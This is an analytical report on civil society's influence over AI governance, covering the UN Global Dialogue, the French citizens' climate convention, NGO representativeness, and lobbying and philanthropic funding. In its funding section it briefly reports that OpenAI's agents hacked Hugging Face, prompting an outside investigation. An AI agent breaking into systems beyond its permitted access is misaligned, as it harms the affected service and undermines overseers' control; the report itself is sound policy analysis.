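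Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. In an October 2026 open letter, *Centering human rights in AI governance* (2026), MAP-AI asks that the summits mobilise resources and hold governments and companies to their earlier commitments. MAP-AI is a joint project of an Indian law university's research centre and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, investors, academics and civil society organisations. Its request would be a useful test of the Geneva summit, because anyone can check whether the agenda includes the safety promises the 16 companies made in Seoul.

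### The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

On July 6 and 7, 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Unlike the summits, it was open to all 193 member states. The UN counted more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, a figure repeated in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, along with over 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, universities and elsewhere. By either count, access was far wider than at Bletchley Park. The United States sent a White House adviser rather than a senior politician.

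According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, people could not attend the dialogue in a purely personal capacity, and organisations needed accreditation. The UN had consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that civil society sent more of these than any other group, and that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. They add that it was unclear how the UN would use this input.

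In April, 32 organisations had written to the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. In their letter, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the organisations asked for non-governmental participants to have at least half of the speaking time and be able to answer governments directly. They also asked for a civil society representative to assist the co-chairs, background papers at least seven working days in advance, and published reports explaining how the UN had dealt with each contribution. The reports matter most for measuring influence, because they would show which proposals had changed something and why others had not.

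The organisers gave civil society some part in the dialogue. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* describes a plan for a government and a non-governmental representative to co-chair each thematic session. In the high-level segment on the second day, Chima gave a keynote address on behalf of APC, a civil society network of 73 member organisations. In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Chima (2026) warned against designing AI institutions as if earlier work on the internet had not happened.

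Speaking time was always going to be short. If the sessions had run for eight hours a day and non-governmental participants had received half the time, 1,000 organisations would have had less than 30 seconds each. They could be heard only through coalitions. According to a United Nations transcript, speakers at the session on AI's opportunities had to register beforehand, which makes it harder to respond to what a minister has just said.

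In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions praised the co-chairs but found that governments and other participants had few opportunities to talk directly, and that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented. They also asked the UN to confirm speakers' places and to announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead.

The coalitions also listed what they wanted in the co-chairs' summary, the Dialogue's main product. They asked for a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing and using AI. They also asked for bans or moratoria on particular uses, such as mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These restrictions would cover both present harms and catastrophic risks. The coalitions wanted compulsory environmental assessments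 too, with figures comparable between countries.

The co-chairs released an 18-page summary on September 8. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging.

1. AI has great promise, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Countries remain divided by unequal infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation to close the gaps.
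3. Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so countries need to cooperate and involve other groups.

The third area, human rights, resembles one of civil society's main demands. But human rights were already one of the Dialogue's four official themes before it met, so this area of agreement might have emerged whoever attended. The second area, capacity-building, more clearly reflects governments' priorities. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group in the written consultation to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. None of the four areas is mainly about safety, although the first refers to risks.

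A list of agreements would leave out a demand that several governments opposed, however many organisations supported it. Governments disagreed about human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of them in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that speaks for most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported red lines and named them as one of four priorities, according to IISD, so campaigners could not claim sole credit if governments eventually adopted some.

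A summary would not be binding, even if it included every civil society demand. Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, and that the problem now is getting someone to act. They want the UN to create formal ways for evidence from communities to shape its priorities and findings, and to help national regulators enforce rules.

### Before the second session in May 2027

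More will be at stake at the second session, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027. A text negotiated by governments can have more effect than a summary written by two ambassadors, but civil society has no automatic place in the negotiation. The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both became weaker during such negotiations.

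The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes substantial agreement harder. Adding a thousand organisations could make it harder still. A government might reasonably prefer to negotiate a short text among fewer people, then publish it for comment while it can still change.

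The five coalitions want consultations online and in each region, help with visas, and a way to contribute for people who cannot attend or get a chance to speak. They also want the co-chairs to consult widely at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which falls between the two sessions. Aneja and Gupta go further, proposing permanent regional meetings with the money and authority to shape the Dialogue's priorities. The proposed citizens' track would also bring the conclusions of public deliberation into the Dialogue.

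MAP-AI's open letter, published on October 2 with 80 signatories, makes three broader recommendations. Governments and companies should base AI rules on international human rights law. They should not use urgency as an excuse to shut out people who do not work for the companies, and they should develop several connected initiatives instead of a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator. The signatories welcome warnings from AI companies' leaders and employees, but ask that these warnings add to concern about documented harms rather than displace it.

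*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares the letter, which had 84 signatories by November, with three other recent ones. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help gain time to deal with emerging risks. More than 200 people signed a letter in September on the conditions that independent evaluators of AI need, and 141 signed another in October on the principles of evaluation. All four letters favour independent oversight, but few people signed more than one, and Pielemeier, who runs the Global Network Initiative, sees a serious lack of coordination.

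Sending separate letters could reduce the organisations' influence. A government that receives four letters can grant the easiest request and say it has listened. The organisations also have different priorities. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance want the Dialogue to commit to tackling corporate impunity and investing in public computing power, while MAP-AI concentrates on human rights law and existing institutions. These priorities are compatible, but they do not give diplomats a single civil society position.

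### The French climate convention

The best-known attempt to measure a citizens' assembly's influence comes from climate policy. In October 2019 France asked 150 people chosen by lottery to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met over seven weekends and produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to Parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations. In June 2020 he accepted 146 and rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit.

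Counts of how many proposals the government adopted differ widely. In March 2021, Reporterre, a French environmental news site, classed 10 percent of the proposals as adopted unchanged, 37 percent as altered or weakened, and 53 percent as rejected. The government has claimed that it has carried out, or is carrying out, more than 100 of them in whole or in part. The main climate law, passed in August 2021, drew on fewer than 50, because some proposals needed only regulations or money and others depended on the EU.

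Reporterre's figures give a success rate of 10 percent if only unchanged proposals count, and 47 percent if altered ones count too. The government's higher figure also includes work in progress and measures taken after March 2021. The number of proposals that "became law" therefore depends on what counts as the same proposal, which measures count as law, and the cutoff date.

Domestic flights show how much depends on these choices. The citizens wanted to end flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. Flights from Paris to Marseille, which is just over three hours away by train, are therefore still legal. Officials and campaigners could disagree about whether the law adopted the proposal or gutted it. The government had already demanded a similar limit from Air France in return for financial help in the spring of 2020, before the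 citizens presented their final report, so the convention may have changed very little on this point.

Counting proposals also treats them all as equally important. A government could adopt 100 small measures, reject the ten that would cut emissions most, and report a success rate of 91 percent. In February 2021, the citizens gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its response to their proposals, and 2.5 out of 10 for whether its decisions would meet the emissions target fairly.

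Despite these disputes, the French convention's effect is easier to judge than the UN Dialogue's. Its members published a numbered list of proposals and the president made a promise, so anyone could compare the two. The Dialogue's 1,500 submissions went to co-chairs who had promised much less. An assembly on AI that wants to know whether it has had any effect should make its proposals specific enough to check and say which ones matter most.

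### How many governments consult

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* compares 135 countries and jurisdictions, using evidence that local researchers collected between November 2023 and September 2025. One of its indicators covers whether governments have ways for civil society organisations to be consulted on AI policy, take part in it or oversee it (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026). Financial Nigeria reports that only 36 countries, or about 27 percent, do.

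That figure measures access rather than influence, since a government can ignore its consultative committee or listen informally without having one. The researchers relied on public evidence, so they may have missed mechanisms in secretive governments. They chose countries partly by whether a suitable researcher was available. Still, they assessed 615 initiatives by civil society organisations, which suggests that official channels are scarcer than organisations willing to use them.

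The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which reviews how its mostly rich member countries make rules, has repeatedly found that governments are readier to ask for comments than to explain what they did with them. In its 2023 survey of people in 30 countries, only about a third thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN published the submissions to its Dialogue together with an overview. Outsiders can therefore check who asked for what, but an overview of comments does not explain why officials accepted or rejected them.

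### Participation for show

Critics call it participation-washing when an authority consults people to make a decision look legitimate but does not change the decision. A minister can then cite the consultation as proof of public support, and even objectors' attendance may be counted as consent. Charities also have to spend money on staff and travel that could have gone to a court case or a local campaign.

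Officials may consider an argument honestly and reject it, so a consultation can be sincere even if it changes nothing. A better test of sincerity is whether the decision was still open when the consultation began. If a ministry has already signed a contract for a fraud detector, it is too late to ask claimants about it. It is also a bad sign if officials publish no draft, refuse to say who will decide, or keep the main question off the agenda. The clearest sign of good faith is a written reply that gives reasons for rejecting proposals, together with at least one change that officials did not want to make.

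A modest British example does better on these tests than most global meetings. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI. More than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks, and many stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies says this led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. Davies's organisation worked on the project and has an interest in its success, so the claim needs checking against the earlier standards. But one department had the power to change those standards, and no participant in Geneva had that power over the world's AI rules.

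Organisations can reasonably defend their decision to keep attending meetings without visible results, because people who are there early learn how the process works, meet the officials and help write the procedures for later meetings, when there is more to decide. Environmental organisations took part in negotiating the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public access to environmental information and decisions. The system that followed lets members of the public complain about governments that break the treaty, and lets environmental organisations nominate candidates for the committee that considers these complaints.

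MAP-AI may be at the start of something similar. According to its *MAP AI Literature Review*, its founders launched it in 2025 to increase the influence of civil society and academics at the New Delhi summit. It then made submissions to the UN Dialogue. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a meeting that MAP-AI held in Geneva straight afterwards with companies, academics and international bodies. MAP-AI has gained access quickly, but no change in a government's rules can yet be traced to it.

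The defence is weaker if nobody says when to expect the influence. An organisation could decide in advance which change it expects and by what date, and spend its money elsewhere if the change does not come. Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, so unless governments renew it, May 2027 will be the last chance for campaigners taking part at the UN to change the text.

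## Whom do civil society organisations speak for, and who pays them?

If governments gave civil society organisations more influence over AI, that influence would go to people whom voters cannot choose or remove. The staff of these organisations also tend to differ from the people they speak for. For example, a policy officer who writes about software that detects benefit fraud may never have claimed a benefit. The organisations also need money, so their funders may decide which issues they work on. On this view, a minister who consults charities may hear only their donors' priorities.

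An organisation is accountable only if particular people can find out what it is doing and make it stop. When asked whom they speak for, civil society organisations often reply that they are close to the people AI affects. *Pathways to inclusion*, a policy brief from the ethics network Globethics, calls civil society "rooted in communities and accountable to the public interest", but "the public interest" does not identify anyone who could stop an organisation.

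### Four grounds for a claim to speak

An organisation's claim to speak can rest on its members, its leaders' own experience of the problem, its expertise, or a cause that cannot speak for itself.

Membership is the easiest of these to check. The AFL-CIO brings together American unions with nearly 15 million members. The members elect their unions' leaders, directly or through delegates, and the unions' delegates elect the federation's. A member who dislikes the federation's position on AI can vote against the leadership or leave. But only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and few of them joined because of its views on AI. The AFL-CIO therefore has a good claim to speak about automated dismissals, and a weaker one about whether OpenAI should release a model that can attack computer networks. Its members also disagree. Construction unions, for instance, want the jobs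 that data centres bring.

The Data Labelers Association in Kenya can credibly claim to speak for data labellers because its founders did this low-paid work for AI companies. They know the pay and conditions from experience, while a charity in London would have to ask workers about them. However, labelling data in Nairobi may be quite different from labelling it in Manila, and a founder who becomes a full-time campaigner gradually loses touch with the work. To remain credible, the association needs new leaders who have done the job recently.

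The Midas Project, an American nonprofit that monitors AI companies, relies on expertise. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that its founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. The group produced The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on how the company has changed since it was a little-known nonprofit. The report's accuracy does not depend on whether Johnston represents anyone, and readers can check it. The Midas Project has also organised a letter with 10,000 signatures, but the signatories did not appoint Johnston to speak for them on anything else.

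The Future of Life Institute is partly defending people who are not yet born when it warns that AI could end humanity. An AI company could claim to speak for the same people by arguing that anyone born in 2100 would want it to develop new medicines as fast as possible. Future generations cannot join or run either organisation, or correct what it says on their behalf. The institute therefore has to persuade people by argument, and it gains no authority from the number of people it says it is protecting. Save the Elephants can count the elephants it defends, but they cannot correct its claims either.

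How strong an organisation's claim must be depends on the role it wants. A witness at a hearing needs useful knowledge. An organisation that wants a vote or a veto should show that the people bound by the result had some part in choosing the organisation. The Midas Project would be suited to testifying, but not to making binding decisions. Where no organisation has a strong enough claim to decide, citizens chosen by lottery are one alternative.

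### The CIVICUS survey

Most organisations that could claim a say on AI are not trying to influence it. In CIVICUS's survey of its members, 17 percent had tried, or about 50 organisations if all 293 respondents answered the question. CIVICUS also interviewed seven experts, at least three of them in November 2025, and held a discussion with eight organisations that use AI. Its researchers were still consulting sources in May 2026.

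The respondents all belonged to one network and chose whether to reply, so the percentages may not hold for civil society as a whole. Organisations already interested in AI had more reason to reply, and if they did reply more often, the true share that does advocacy is below 17 percent.

Respondents named secrecy and hostile governments as obstacles, along with a shortage of money and trained staff. Thirty-eight percent complained that developers do not explain how their systems work. A Nigerian respondent said there were too few local experts to audit companies' systems, so campaigners could not credibly challenge them. Organisations in Argentina asked about a new government unit that uses AI for security, including surveillance of social media, and got no answer.

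Organisations in poorer countries have further problems. Meetings take place in English, and joining online instead of travelling helps little where connections are poor or data is expensive. Criticising a government's surveillance can also be dangerous. By CIVICUS's ratings, only 7.2 percent of the world's people live in countries where civil society is free or faces fairly minor restrictions. Some respondents feared that their governments would retaliate or cancel their registration. An Afghan organisation said it did no advocacy on AI, partly for security reasons.

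### What each side spends

Budgets are hard to compare because each count covers something different. For lobbying in Washington, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) adds up the spending of three companies, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers a wider group earlier in the year. The Brussels figure comes from Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, and the election total comes from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The first two rows of the table repeat earlier figures on grants.

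| Who pays | What for | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and philanthropists | AI safety grants | 2024 to mid-2026 | About $134 million a year |
| Ten American foundations | AI's effects on work, democracy and other subjects | Five-year pledge | $100 million a year |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Federal lobbying | July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million |
| Meta | Federal lobbying | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million |
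| Eleven technology companies and their trade associations | Federal lobbying | January to March 2026 | $20 million |
| The digital industry | Lobbying EU institutions | 2025 | €151 million a year |
| AI super PACs on both sides | Elections to Congress | 2026 election cycle | $79 million |

At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would together spend about $30 million a year on federal lobbying, less than a quarter of the yearly total for AI safety grants. It is therefore too simple to say that the industry outspends everyone who worries about AI. But much of the grant money pays for research, while all the lobbying money is spent on influencing officials. The lobbying totals also leave out advertising and most of what the new data centre lobby will spend, but they include lobbying on subjects that have little to do with AI.

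The imbalance is plainer in Brussels. Digital Watch reports an estimated 890 full-time technology lobbyists there, up from 699 in 2023. In the first half of 2025, companies declared 146 meetings with the European Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament. Ibison reports in *AI and countervailing power in the UK* that the European AI and Society Fund, one of the main funders of civil society work on AI in Europe, supports more than 40 organisations with over €8 million. The digital industry spends that much on lobbying in about three weeks.

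Some of the AI industry's spending on American elections supports candidates who campaign on AI safety. In June, the super PAC network Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier models, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Its Anthropic-backed rival, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

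In the Bores race, most of the money was on the side of regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". By October, committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of election money, while Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the previous quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

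### How money can change an agenda

Funders seldom have to give orders, because organisations learn which proposals get grants. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that "there is way too much money to do favourable work on AI". Verma's examples included guardrails, red lines and setting up a safety institute. Verma said the money disappeared for anyone who argued that police or welfare offices might not need AI at all. This is one person's experience, but it points to a problem that grant totals cannot show, because they leave out rejected projects.

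Organisations that take a company's money may become less willing to criticise it. The best-known case in technology policy dates from June 2017, when Barry Lynn, who led a team studying monopolies at the American think tank New America, praised the European Union for fining Google €2.4 billion. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation had given New America more than $21 million over the years. In August, New America parted with Lynn and his team. Its president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's behaviour towards colleagues. Even if that was the whole reason, the episode could have discouraged other researchers who depended on Google's money from criticising the company.

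The terms of a gift can reduce this risk or just move it. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits and let them decide how to use it. That freedom protects a recipient's agenda while the grant lasts, though the recipient might still hesitate to criticise OpenAI before the next round. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it is spent on elections. But if the gift pays for policy work that other donors would have funded, it frees their money for elections.

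A less obvious problem with philanthropy for AI safety is that much of it comes from fortunes that grow when AI companies do well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI asked to investigate after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI had gone public. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of theirs.

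If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, 5 percent of its shares would be worth $100 billion, and an 80 percent fall in its value would reduce that to $20 billion. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely a fall of that size is within two years and how much AI safety funding would be lost. A strict law could cause such a fall, so a charity that expects some of these shares would have a financial reason to prefer milder laws, even if no donor ever mentioned the subject. There is no evidence that this incentive affected Redwood's investigation of OpenAI.

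Some anti-poverty charities are now in the same position. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving promised the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, a share of the future proceeds from its AI and biosecurity investments, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The charity does not campaign on AI, so there is little advocacy for the money to influence. A similar promise would matter more to an organisation that does campaign on AI, such as Oxfam.

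Donors can also influence which subjects the public hears about. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement will spend that sum on journalism about AI. If the grants are for stories about loss of control, even honest reporters may cover that subject more often than wrongful benefit decisions.

General charitable funders have no particular stake in AI, but they can be timid. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) accuse the biggest American donors of deferring to the president's politics. They cite a survey in which 69 percent of nonprofits reported funding cuts in 2025. An organisation that has just lost much of its income will find it hard to refuse money from an AI company. In Britain, the National Lottery Community Fund has announced £3 million to help communities shape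 AI, according to *What does an inclusive, community-led AI revolution look like?* (2026), a sponsored article in Prospect. This money is unusually independent because lottery players have no common position on AI, but the sum is small.

### The Rowntree workshop

In November 2024, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation brought together people from government, universities, unions, the media and elsewhere to discuss countervailing power, or forces that can check the dominant AI companies. The foundation had listed eight sources of this power, and according to Ibison, each was constrained in some way.

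| Source of power | What it can do | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | Set and enforce legal limits | The drive for economic growth, and competing political interests |
| Civil society | Mobilise opinion and speak up for marginalised groups | Little money or political influence |
| Universities and research institutes | Provide independent analysis | Companies' control over computing power, data and code |
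| Workers and unions | Protect rights and jobs | Difficulty raising money for their ideas |
| Competing companies | Offer more responsible products | Large firms that own whole supply chains |
| Media and whistleblowers | Expose bad behaviour | Aggressive non-disclosure agreements |
| Funders and investors | Steer technology and support the other groups | No joint effort by British funders |
| Corporate governance | Set rules inside companies | Dependence on laws with a narrow scope |

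Participants thought secrecy and a shortage of resources weakened all eight. Some questioned whether government belonged on the list. The British government had set up a public register of the algorithms its departments use, but it held only 23 records even after a new batch was added.

Campaigners also lacked a simple demand. The groups that had pushed for Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, all asked for a "duty of care", which made sense to both bereaved parents and fraud victims. Participants knew of nothing similar for AI. The 2025 statement against superintelligence has since provided a simple demand, but a debt charity is unlikely to make it a top priority.

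### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was suing to stop the company from becoming a more conventional for-profit, and some of the nonprofits also opposed the change.

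The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, had taken Musk's side early on, and OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. There was some reason for this suspicion, since Musk had given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena.

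The recipients saw the subpoenas as intimidation. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, as Calvin sat down to dinner. Kwon said this was standard procedure. In an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not exist. OpenAI also asked for Encode's communications about SB 53, the California bill on frontier models that Encode was sponsoring, which had no obvious connection with Musk's lawsuit. Kwon replied that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on it.

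*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that another recipient, the campaign group Ekō, said it had a history of campaigning against Musk. The Midas Project, which had one employee, afterwards had trouble getting insurance. OpenAI risked little by being wrong about a group that could not easily afford lawyers to prove the mistake.

The courts never settled whether OpenAI had meant to intimidate anyone. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on August 29, 2025, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI would have to wait for further evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any part Meta had played in it. The ruling limited what OpenAI could demand but did not address its motives. Calvin said that Encode objected to its subpoena and never heard back. SB 53 became law a month after the ruling. OpenAI continued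 to complain about Musk, and in April 2026 it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him, according to *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

Public officials have used the same method. Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a court blocked a subpoena from West Virginia's attorney general to environmental nonprofits.

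### The comparison with companies and officials

Civil society organisations can fairly reply that companies and officials face the same questions. The public did not elect Sam Altman either, and AI executives have less in common with most of their users than debt advisers have with debtors. An executive who owns shares has a more direct financial interest in releasing a model than most charities have in opposing it. Officials answer to an elected government, but politicians accept campaign money from the people they regulate. Any rule that barred the Midas Project from giving evidence because it takes outside money would also bar OpenAI.

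This reply defends an organisation's right to take part, but it does not show that the organisation represents anyone. When a company such as Nvidia asks for looser export controls, a minister knows it is acting in its own interest. A charity that says it speaks for the poor is making a larger claim, and should be able to say which poor people it asked.

Disclosure would help with both. Governments could require everyone who lobbies them on AI, charities and companies alike, to publish their main funders and any conditions on the money. The rule would need proper enforcement. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the super PAC network routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and that a watchdog has alleged a breach of disclosure rules. The rule would also need exceptions, because naming donors can be dangerous in a country where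 the government punishes critics. For this reason, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists.

Pooled funds make organisations less dependent on any one donor. The European AI and Society Fund combines money from 14 funders, so if each gave the same amount, losing one would cut its grants by about 7 percent. An organisation that gets 80 percent of its income from one foundation could not survive losing that foundation. Pooling helps less if the funders have the same priorities, and it would add little independence if all of them had made their money from AI shares.

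Organisers could also pay people to take part, as Snohomish County did with its assembly members. CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* recommends bringing more unions, artists, environmental and anti-racist movements, and groups from poorer countries into coalitions on AI. Many of these groups cannot afford to travel to UN meetings. Sending 100 people at $4,000 each would cost $400,000, about 5 percent of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in three months. The companies could pay for this, provided that someone else chose who went.
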